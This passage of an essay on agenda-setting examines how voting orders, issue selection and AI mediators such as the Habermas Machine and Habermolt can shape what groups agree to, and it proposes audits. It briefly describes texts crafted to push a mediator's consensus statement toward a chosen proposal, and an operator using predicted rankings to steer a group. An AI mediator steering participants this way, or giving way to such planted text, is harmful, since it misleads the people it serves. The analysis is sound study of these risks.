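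However, a lottery can produce a bad order as easily as a good one. If Dina, Eli and Fay vote sincerely on P, Q, R and S in an amendment agenda, the 12 possible orders give these results.

| Final result | Number of orders |
|---|---|
| P | 5 |
| Q | 3 |
| S | 3 |
| R | 1 |

The committee therefore has a one in 12 chance of adopting R, although all three members prefer Q to R. They could prevent this by agreeing to remove, before they draw, any option that everyone ranks below some other option.

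A chair who can't choose the order may still be able to choose which options go into the draw. With Ann, Ben and Cal, each option starts with a one in three chance of winning. Suppose a chair who wants C adds a second version of A, which all three members rank just below the original. C now wins in five of the 12 possible orders, the two versions of A win in four between them, and B wins in three. The addition helps C, which beats both versions of A, and hurts B, which loses to both. A lottery therefore works best when someone other than the chair settles the list of options.

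### Comparing every pair

If the group compares every option with every other, the order of the comparisons doesn't matter, and a Condorcet winner on the ballot always wins. This also stops a chair from dividing the options into sets, as in the imaginary flying club. It doesn't help an option that never reaches the ballot.

Separate votes quickly become impractical. Ten options make 45 pairs, and 300 make 44,850. Each member could instead write down one ranking, from which a clerk can work out every comparison, but nobody can sensibly rank 300 fleets. *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation* (2025) analyses a way to divide the work, in which many small groups each discuss just two options and report the better one. The *Copeland rule* then uses their reports to choose the option that wins the most pairwise contests.

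The analysis concerns *metric distortion*, which compares, in the worst case, the voters' total distance from the chosen option with their total distance from the best available one. Under natural assumptions about how discussion works, even groups of three or four can achieve lower distortion than is possible without deliberation. These mathematical results assume that a group's choice depends on how strongly its members prefer each option, which might not hold if one member is persuasive or domineering.

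Members can also exploit pairwise comparison by misstating their rankings. In the committee of five, M beats both X and Y. Suppose the two supporters of Y, whose true second choice is M, claim to rank M last. X now appears to beat M by four votes to one, while M still beats Y and Y still beats X. The false rankings create a cycle, so there is no longer a clear winner. If the committee breaks the tie by lot, the supporters of Y get an equal chance of Y, M or X instead of the certainty of M. Whether they would take that gamble depends on how much they dislike X.

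A real cycle also needs a tie-breaking rule. If the chair breaks ties, she has the same power over Ann, Ben and Cal that she had when she chose the order.

### A right to raise new issues

In the choice between a road and a library, the chair got the road by keeping the discussion on cost. Voter 3 wants the library, so she has a reason to mention noise. If the rules guarantee her time to speak, voter 2 is more likely to give noise its full weight. A right to speak helps only if someone knows about the issue and has a motive to raise it. If only the chair knew about the night lorries, that right wouldn't bring them into the discussion.

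Letting members raise new issues makes the meeting longer. It may also make the group easier to steer if members can turn each new issue into a new clause. Someone could then attach a wrecking amendment, or lead the group through a series of changes like the one that left Gil, Hana and Ivo with a budget they all disliked. A group can reduce this risk by letting members discuss any issue but requiring amendments to stay on the original subject.

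Supporters of the road could exploit the right to raise issues by raising ten minor ones, so that noise gets only a few minutes. Equal time for every issue would make this tactic work better. The group could instead ask members to write down what matters to them before the discussion starts, and then divide the time accordingly.

None of these safeguards would stop the expert who gets a harmful reform passed by truthfully naming the one person who will lose. A right to raise issues would even protect the expert. The voters in that example needed a different decision rule, such as unanimity.

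### Does deliberation make a group harder to steer?

Many theorists hope that discussion will protect groups from manipulation. Noggle quotes the political scientist James Fishkin, who recommends deliberation as the remedy, and Assaf Sharon, who warns that public discussion creates new opportunities to manipulate opinion. Part of this disagreement can be tested by checking whether deliberation makes majority cycles rarer, because the order of pairwise votes affects the outcome among sincere voters only when there is such a cycle.

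It could do so by making preferences *single-peaked*, which means that the group can arrange the options on a line so that each person likes options less the further they lie from their favourite in either direction. Suppose the group is choosing how to generate electricity. Coal is cheap but dirty, wind is clean but expensive, and gas lies between them. If everyone thinks of the choice as cost against cleanliness, people who favour coal will rank gas second and wind last, and people who favour wind will rank gas second and coal last. They still disagree about which option is best, but there can be no cycle, and with an odd number of voters the median voter's favourite is a Condorcet winner.

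No such line fits all three of Ann's, Ben's and Cal's rankings. With the options in the order A, B, C, Ann's and Ben's rankings fit, but Cal's doesn't, because he ranks both ends above the middle. Every other order also fails to fit at least one person's ranking.

List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, used nine Deliberative Polls, covering thirteen issues, to measure the largest share of participants whose rankings fit a single line. For Ann, Ben and Cal the share is two thirds, the lowest possible for three options without ties. In a Deliberative Poll, organisers interview a random sample of people, send them balanced briefing materials and bring them together for a weekend. Participants discuss the subject in small groups with neutral moderators, put questions to panels of experts and policy-makers who disagree,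 and then answer the interview questions again.

List and colleagues expected deliberation to matter most on issues that people had not already discussed in everyday life.

| Prior public attention | Issues | Average share before | Average share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Texas electricity policies (six polls), sharing tax revenue around New Haven | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Moderate | Goals for Texas electricity (three polls) | 0.31 | 0.42 |
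| High | New Haven airport, Australian head of state, British monarchy | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The largest increase, from 0.52 to 0.80, was on sharing tax revenue, where the options ran naturally from full local control to compulsory sharing. Agreement on first choices fell on nine of the thirteen issues, so participants were not simply coming to agree about what to do. On the ten issues with a usable measure of knowledge, the increase averaged 0.15 in the half of participants who knew more at the end and 0.05 in the other half. This suggests that people were learning about the options, and not merely copying the rankings of politicians they liked.

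An experiment within the New Haven poll supports the view that the discussion caused the change. Half the participants discussed the airport first, and the other half discussed tax revenue first. In each half, the increase on tax revenue came largely or entirely while that half was discussing it.

The results are less reassuring about agenda setters than they may seem, because the participants had a Condorcet winner on all thirteen issues both before and after they deliberated. If they had voted sincerely on single options in pairs, a chair could not have changed the result by changing the order of the votes, even without the deliberation. Deliberation may have made a cycle less likely, but it did not remove an existing one.

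The Condorcet winner did change on eight of the thirteen issues. Australian participants, for example, began by favouring a directly elected president and ended by favouring one appointed by parliament. These changes suggest that a biased organiser might have a good deal of influence, although they are not evidence of steering, since the polls had balanced materials and neutral moderators. Someone who persuades a group to see electricity as a choice between cost and cleanliness helps to decide which option lies in the middle, and a different issue, such as reliability, might put another option there. Deliberation could therefore give a chair less influence through the order of votes and more through the choice of issues.

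Riker suggested in 1982 that discussion could prevent cycles by giving voters a common view of the political dimension, but he expected this only on "issues of minor importance". List and colleagues reply that an issue, such as electricity supply, can be important without getting much public attention.

Later work gives reasons for caution. Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, simulated deliberation on a computer and found that it tends to *create* irrational group preferences when participants are strongly biased towards their own opinions. They also argue that when people can be indifferent between options, as in their simulations, agreeing on how to think about the choice doesn't produce the kind of order that prevents cycles. Simulated people change their minds by the modeller's rules, so these results show what can happen, and the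 Deliberative Polls, with their trained moderators, may have avoided it.

It is also uncertain how long the effects of deliberation last, since participants in the polls answered the final questions at the end of the weekend. In *Deliberation in Group Decisions*, Jachimowicz and Puppe (2025) studied this in a laboratory. Their participants chose amounts of money instead of ranking options, so the experiment doesn't test whether preferences become single-peaked. Each of 216 people first decided alone how to split a small sum between themselves and a refugee organisation. They then discussed the question in groups of three by anonymous chat, voted on it, and decided again alone.

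On average, participants kept 6.3 points out of 10 when deciding alone, voted to keep 5.5 in their groups, and kept 6.1 when alone again. In groups made up only of people who had kept a lot, the averages were 9.0, 7.2 and 8.6. Of the 37 groups in which the median vote decided the result, 29 voted unanimously, although unanimity was not required. Jachimowicz and Puppe suggest that the participants were following a social norm. If so, the discussion changed their votes more than their preferences. If other groups behave in the same way, a chair who can choose whether to hold the vote right after the discussion or a week later has another way to influence the result.

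## What can an AI mediator select, and is that manipulation?

So far a person has always chosen the options, issues or information that a group considers, but software can now do part of this work. An *AI mediator* is an AI system that collects a group's opinions, then drafts, selects or summarises statements for the group to consider. It can draft dozens of possible compromises in seconds, and the members may see only a few of them. Whoever runs it therefore has several ways to change what the group agrees to, and some views may disappear without anyone planning it.

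### How the Habermas Machine reaches a statement

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built and named after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist of public discussion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom. Small groups, usually of five, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The members never spoke to one another. Each question took about 15 minutes and went through these steps:

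1. Each member spends five minutes writing a private opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A large language model, which is a system trained to produce text, drafts many candidate statements from the opinions.
3. A separate model predicts from each member's opinion how that member would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the machine shows the members one or more of the top candidates.
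5. The members rank what they see, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
6. Each member writes a private critique of the winner. The machine drafts and selects revised statements, and the members rank those.
7. The members choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The members therefore vote only on drafts that did well in a simulated election. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives 32 drafts as an example. If the machine shows the members four of those, they never see the other 28.

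Selection happens at four points.

| Point in the process | What gets selected | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| The question | The issue, and often the options | A chair who words the motion |
| The drafts | The statements that could win | A chair who controls nominations |
| The simulated election | The drafts that members see | A chair who shortens the ballot |
| The text of the statement | The issues it foregrounds | A chair who divides up the discussion time |

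In the 2024 experiments, a language model wrote the questions from a few examples, and the researchers vetted them to avoid provoking offensive comments, leaving about 5,500. One was whether to privatise the National Health Service, a question that invites a yes or no answer. A member who wants to keep the service public but fund it differently can write that in her opinion, but the question doesn't prompt anyone else to consider it.

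### Why the set of drafts matters

Tessler and colleagues mention the *Schulze method* as one way to combine the predicted rankings. It compares every pair of drafts and, if one draft beats each of the others (a Condorcet winner), always picks that draft. The rule in the 2024 machine also prevented near-copies of a draft from splitting its support, which blocks the trick of listing two versions of Y so that X wins.

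But a voting rule can't pick a statement that nobody has drafted. In the committee of five, if the model drafts 32 versions of X and Y but none of M, a version of Y wins, just as Y did when the chair left M off the ballot. In the chair's case, though, the members knew that M existed.

A draft can also change the result without winning. Suppose seven people are discussing the voting age, and the model has drafted one statement that proposes trying a lower age in local elections ("Trial") and another that proposes lowering it for all elections ("Full"). A third possible statement would keep the age at 18 and add lessons on politics ("Lessons").

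| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Trial | Full | Lessons |
| Three | Full | Lessons | Trial |
| Two | Lessons | Trial | Full |

With only two drafts, Trial beats Full by four votes to three. If the model also drafts Lessons, Full beats Lessons and Lessons beats Trial, both by five votes to two, so the majorities form a cycle. When three options form a cycle, the Schulze method sets aside the narrowest majority, here Trial's over Full, so Full wins. Adding Lessons has changed the group's statement from a local trial to a national reform, even though Lessons loses and nobody has changed their mind.

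The 2024 machine did little to prevent such effects. According to Tessler and colleagues, it avoided producing the same draft twice but had no special mechanism to make the drafts diverse or representative. They argue that the drafts should reflect the group's range of opinion, and want better ways to measure whether the drafts do.

### Polis and generative social choice

Polis, an online platform for public consultation, leaves more of the drafting to participants. They write short statements and vote on one another's. The software groups people who vote alike and maps where the groups agree and disagree. Nobody has to condense the opinions into one text, so a minority can remain visible on the map.

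Polis still involves selection. The organisers choose the topic, and they can add statements and screen out others. When there are too many statements for anyone to vote on them all, the order in which people see them also matters. Somebody also has to decide which results to report first. *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, a review of public-participation projects, notes that Polis aims to promote consensus statements, and that one project grew out of a worry that overemphasising consensus could be dangerous. Suppose almost everyone in a city agrees that buses should be clean, but people are split over charging drivers to enter the centre. A report that leads with points of consensus will put clean buses first, although the city council may need to know more about the charge.

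*Generative social choice*, an approach that Sara Fish and colleagues introduced in 2023, selects a short list of statements with a mathematical guarantee about whom the list represents. If 20 people need a list of four statements, for example, the method assigns five people to each statement to represent them. It guarantees that no group of five or more people would all rate some other statement at least 8 out of 10 while each rating their assigned statement below 8. The same holds for any other rating level.

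This guarantee covers every possible statement, including those nobody has drafted, so it addresses the omission of M more directly than a voting rule does. However, the proof assumes that the language model can find the statement that best suits any set of people and predict their ratings correctly, and real models can only approximate this.

Even with a perfect model, four people who share a view are too few to be guaranteed a statement on the list. The guarantee also doesn't cover how the question is worded or which of the four statements officials later act on. If the group needs a single statement, the guarantee rules one out only when every member would rate it below some level and every member would rate another at or above that level. In the committee of five, Y could still win because its two supporters are satisfied with it.

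### What the 2024 experiments showed

In the main comparison, 75 groups of six each had one member who acted as mediator. The researchers chose this person at random, trained them and paid them a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members compared the mediator's statement with the machine's, and preferred the machine's 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after Tessler and colleagues controlled for length. Outside readers found the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority view, but saw no difference in how well the two kinds included the minority view.

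In three further sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time. Members' positions also moved closer together, which did not happen when people only read one another's opinions. The researchers found no sign that bias in the machine's statements explained these shifts.

Much of this success comes from selection. When the researchers removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, they found that the simulated election contributed most to members' endorsement. This is good evidence that the machine can find a statement people like among its own drafts. But endorsement ratings can't show whether members would have preferred a statement the machine never drafted or never showed them, and researchers would have to show them that statement to find out.

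In surveys, participants said they almost never felt unwanted pressure and usually felt they had influenced the outcome. But people can think a procedure is fair while it steers them, as in Plott and Merlob's experiment.

### Do minority views survive?

The Habermas Machine's first statements weighted majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to how many people held them. The statements revised after the critiques gave the minority more than its proportional share of weight. This may be because people who dislike a draft have more to criticise.

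Ordinary summaries seem to err in the other direction. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) examined 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. Participants said whether they thought their opinion was a minority one, and every language model in the study produced summaries that represented those who said yes less well than the rest. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), citing 2025 work by Zhu and colleagues, adds that such summaries depend on the order in which the model receives the opinions. Someone who sorts a file of opinions by date or postcode could therefore change the summary without knowing it.

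Two questions are too few to show how large this problem is in general. But the finding matters for issue selection, because a minority opinion is often the only one that mentions an issue. If one resident in 1,000 has noticed that a road plan allows lorries at night, leaving her comment out of a summary because it is unusual withholds that fact from everyone else.

Tessler and colleagues suggest handling large groups in stages, for example by dividing 1,000 residents among 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among the tables in each of ten clusters, and finally among the clusters. People could inspect the statements at every level, which would make the process easier to check.

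However, this would bring back the map-maker's problem. If each table's statement leans towards the majority at that table, the seating plan could affect the final statement, just as the district map decided which party won more seats. The effect may be weaker, because a statement can accommodate a minority better than a district election can. Assigning people to tables by lot would at least stop an organiser from choosing the plan that suits her.

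### What happens when the prompt or the drafts change?

The closest thing to a direct test comes from Habermolt, a public website where AI agents take part in discussions on behalf of users. Each agent interviews its user, stores what it learns, and uses this to write opinions, propose statements and rank other agents' proposals, often while the user is away. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) took the opinions from ten discussions and used ten methods to turn them into a single statement.

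Two AI models then judged the results. For representativeness, each judge used the agents' opinions and user profiles to decide which statement suited each agent better, the one from the method under test or one that a language model wrote in a single step from a plain prompt. A score of 0.5 means the two statements did equally well. Each judge also rated actionability, or how readily someone could turn the statement into policy, from 1 to 5. The table shows both judges' scores for five of the methods.

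| Method | Representativeness | Actionability |
|---|---|---|
| One step, plain prompt | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| One step, prompt to be specific | 0.26 / 0.87 | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Habermolt's own method | 0.62 / 0.93 | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| 15 drafts covering distinct policies, ranked by agents | 0.24 / 0.36 | 2.3 / 1.8 |
| 15 drafts stressing minority positions, ranked by agents | 0.14 / 0.23 | 1.9 / 1.3 |

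Changing one instruction in the prompt roughly doubled the actionability score. Low and colleagues call the choice of prompt "a major lever". They also say that agents don't recognise the more specific statement as their own, but the judges disagreed sharply about this. The last two rows differ only in the drafting prompt, and both judges found the statements in the last row less representative. By contrast, counting Habermolt's own rankings another way made little difference. This suggests that anyone checking such a system should examine the drafting at least as closely as the voting rule.

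These results come from ten discussions and rely on AI judges, with no human ratings. They cover how specific and representative each statement was, but not which side it took. They show that a prompt can change the kind of statement a group gets, but not that it can reverse the group's decision on a policy.

Habermolt also shows how users' views can be lost before drafting begins. Opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users were more alike than opinions based on an interview about the topic. In the most extreme discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Users can correct what their agents write, but only 8 of the 91 users with an agent on the site had revised an opinion.

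### Neutral conversations and the group's agenda

Developers often try to prevent steering by telling an AI system to stay neutral. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) includes the full instructions for one such system. The experiment involved 1,173 Americans in groups of three. Before discussing a policy with their group, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that helped them think about their own views, others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

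An AI model scored the discussion transcripts and rated the groups that had used the chatbot about 0.3 standard deviations higher for quality. The chatbot's instructions forbade it to argue for or against the policy, praise or criticise the user's position, or apply emotional pressure. About 30 per cent of its users changed how strongly they agreed with the policy during this stage, compared with 17 per cent of those who watched the video. By the end of the group discussion, however, opinions had moved by similar amounts and in the same direction in all three conditions. Li and colleagues conclude that the chatbot did not systematically steer people.

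This comparison can detect steering by the chatbot, but not by anything the three conditions had in common. Everyone read the same policy statement and background note, which the researchers had chosen. In all three conditions, people moved on average against police use of live facial recognition and against work requirements for Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. The note may have contributed to these shifts, but we can't tell from this experiment.

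The neutrality rules also leave room for selecting issues. Under the instructions, the chatbot may raise a consideration that someone with a different view might have, and it should not pursue side topics just because the user mentions them. Something has to determine which considerations come up and which topics count as side topics.

Suppose the three voters who must choose between a road and a library each talk to a chatbot like this one. The chatbot could follow every neutrality rule in all three conversations but treat noise as a side topic, and voter 2 might then give noise too little weight and vote for the road. A reviewer who read any one transcript would see a polite, balanced conversation. To find the problem, she would have to check which issues were missing from all three. Rules about individual conversations therefore don't control what the group considers. Li and colleagues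 warn that even a carefully designed "neutral" AI could subtly steer public opinion, and call for published prompts and further audits.

### Accidental skew and deliberate steering

The evidence on minority views and similar-sounding opinions concerns skew that the developers did not intend. Deliberate steering would require someone to choose the question, prompt or drafts to get a particular result. No published experiment seems to have shown an operator doing this to a real group without impairing any member's reasoning. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) includes texts written to push a model's consensus statement towards a chosen proposal, but this is outside influence on the mediator, not an operator selecting what members see.

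The possibility is still worth taking seriously. Human agenda setters can fail because they misjudge what members want, like the official who proposed too large a budget. But the operator of an AI mediator has a predicted ranking for every member. She could generate several sets of drafts, see which statement would probably win in each, and show the group the set that leads to the result she wants. She could do this even if every statement were an honest attempt at a compromise.

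A teaching tool called Agora already gives similar feedback to students learning to find consensus. In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) had 44 students draft policies while a language model predicted how 90 interviewees would respond. Each time a student reworded a policy, the predicted support changed. In 82 per cent of cases, the model's predictions matched positions the interviewees had already stated. The tool's purpose is harmless, but someone could use the same feedback to find the wording that gets her own proposal through.

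An operator's influence would still be limited, because the predictions can be wrong, the members rank the final statements themselves, and their critiques may bring back something she left out.

### Can a system manipulate without intending to?

Most of the definitions of manipulation considered earlier, including Whitfield's and Dowding and Oprea's, depend on the influencer's intentions. If an operator picks the drafts so that Y will win, we can treat her under these definitions like the chair who left M off the ballot, with the software as her tool. If the model fails to generate M, nobody counts as a manipulator under these definitions unless we attribute intentions to the model.

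The philosopher Michael Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, offers a definition that doesn't require a plan to mislead. On his account, someone acts manipulatively if two things are true:

- She aims to get another person to do, think or feel something by some method.
- She disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

The influence need not be hidden. In one of Klenk's examples, a marketing expert sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows how the targeting works and why companies do it, yet she begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk thinks the advertisers manipulate her because they choose their method for its effect and don't care whether it shows her any reasons. He also thinks manipulation is often permissible, for example when parents use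 it with young children.

Klenk's account seems to cover the open chair, who told the committee how she had chosen the order of votes. She wanted members to vote so that A won, and she picked the order because it would achieve that, whether or not it showed them any reason to prefer A. The account doesn't cover the chair who drew the order by lot, since she wasn't trying to get anyone to vote a particular way. One could object that the open chair doesn't influence how Ann chooses between A and B, only which choice she faces. Klenk's definition is about getting people to do things, so it fits an agenda setter best when her choice of agenda changes how members vote.

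Whether an AI mediator's selection is manipulative depends largely on what the developer is trying to achieve. A mediator that selects statements purely because people will endorse them resembles the advertisers. It would select a vague statement that everybody likes over an informative one that shows members why they might agree. The Habermas Machine only partly fits this description, because its developers also trained the drafting model on statements that participants had rated as high in quality, and its statements draw on reasons the members gave. Carelessness in Klenk's sense is also different from clumsiness, so a developer who works hard to include members' reasons isn't manipulating them if her model drops one by accident.

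In the later *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) distinguishes acting manipulatively from *being manipulated*. He argues that behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way, and that technology can cause such an injustice without having intentions. Suppose the model that predicts rankings is less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, a risk Tessler and colleagues mention. As a result, the statement these members would prefer loses the simulated election, and they endorse another. If they were entitled to have the system represent their views as accurately as everyone else's, their endorsement may be manipulated even though nobody acted manipulatively.

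On this view, members can be victims of accidental skew, but only if we can say what they were entitled to. The same problem came up in the objections to the open chair. An organisation that adopts an AI mediator could settle part of this question in advance by promising participants, for example, that every issue raised by at least three people will appear in a statement they can vote on.

### Would European law forbid it?

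Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain manipulative uses of AI. The ban requires all of the following:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The objective or effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or a group of persons.
- This happens by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
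- As a result, they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Selection that impairs nobody's judgement would probably fall outside the ban because it doesn't meet the third condition. The words "a group of persons" don't obviously change this. The most natural reading is that the ban protects the group's members from a system that impairs their ability to decide. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the ban support this reading, because they explain impairment in terms of people's ability to choose freely and with good information. They also exclude lawful persuasion from the ban. A lawyer could still argue that a board has its own ability to make informed decisions, and that an operator can impair it by choosing the questions.

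The word "informed" slightly strengthens the case against selection. If an operator removes M and tells members that they have seen every serious proposal, she deceives them and makes their decision less informed. If she removes M and says nothing, they may still be able to make an informed choice among the statements they have. Either way, significant harm would have to be likely for the ban to apply, and it seldom is in a consultation about the voting age. In Noggle's terms, the ban is aimed mainly at tricks and will usually not cover a trap that involves no trick.

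### Checks for AI mediators

An AI mediator can rerun a session repeatedly with the same opinions, whereas a human chair can't repeat a meeting with a different agenda because the members will remember the first one. An auditor could vary the prompt, the order of the opinions and the set of drafts, and count how often the winning position changes. If Trial wins 11 times out of 20 and Full wins nine times, the group should know that its statement depended heavily on the drafts. The members should then choose between Trial and Full themselves, since the predictions may contain the same error in every run. The auditor also needs to fix the number of reruns in advance, because otherwise an operator could keep rerunning the session until she likes the result.

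*Publishing the discarded statements* would reveal some omissions, but not statements that the model never produced. This is practical with 32 drafts, especially if the operator groups near-duplicates, and it is more useful if members can put a discarded statement back on the ballot. *Living constitutions* (2026), a proposal for publicly agreed documents to guide AI models, goes further. Where disagreement persists after discussion, the document would record minority versions of a provision beside the main one, with the same standing, and a minority version could later replace the main one. However, the body that drafts the main text would also draft the minority versions, so it would still have some control over how the minority's case is presented.

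*Letting members write candidates* addresses that gap. On Habermolt, an agent can add a statement when an important position seems to be missing. Low and colleagues expected this to make the results worse, because agents might write statements to win instead of to represent their users, but the method that both judges found most representative included it. An operator could also test the drafting and the simulated election together by planting a few distinctive opinions in a trial session and checking whether their points appear in the drafts that members see.

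Tessler and colleagues propose showing members their predicted rankings so that they can correct mistakes. This would help members whose opinions the model predicts badly, but only if they check the predictions. The low rate of corrections on Habermolt suggests that many won't, so the system should ask members to confirm at least the predictions that affect the result.

None of these checks covers the question itself, which usually comes from the organiser. She could publish the other questions she considered, with her reasons for rejecting them, and let participants propose their own before the session starts. An auditor could then run the same group's opinions through two versions of the question, but a fair test would need fresh opinions, because what people write depends on the question.
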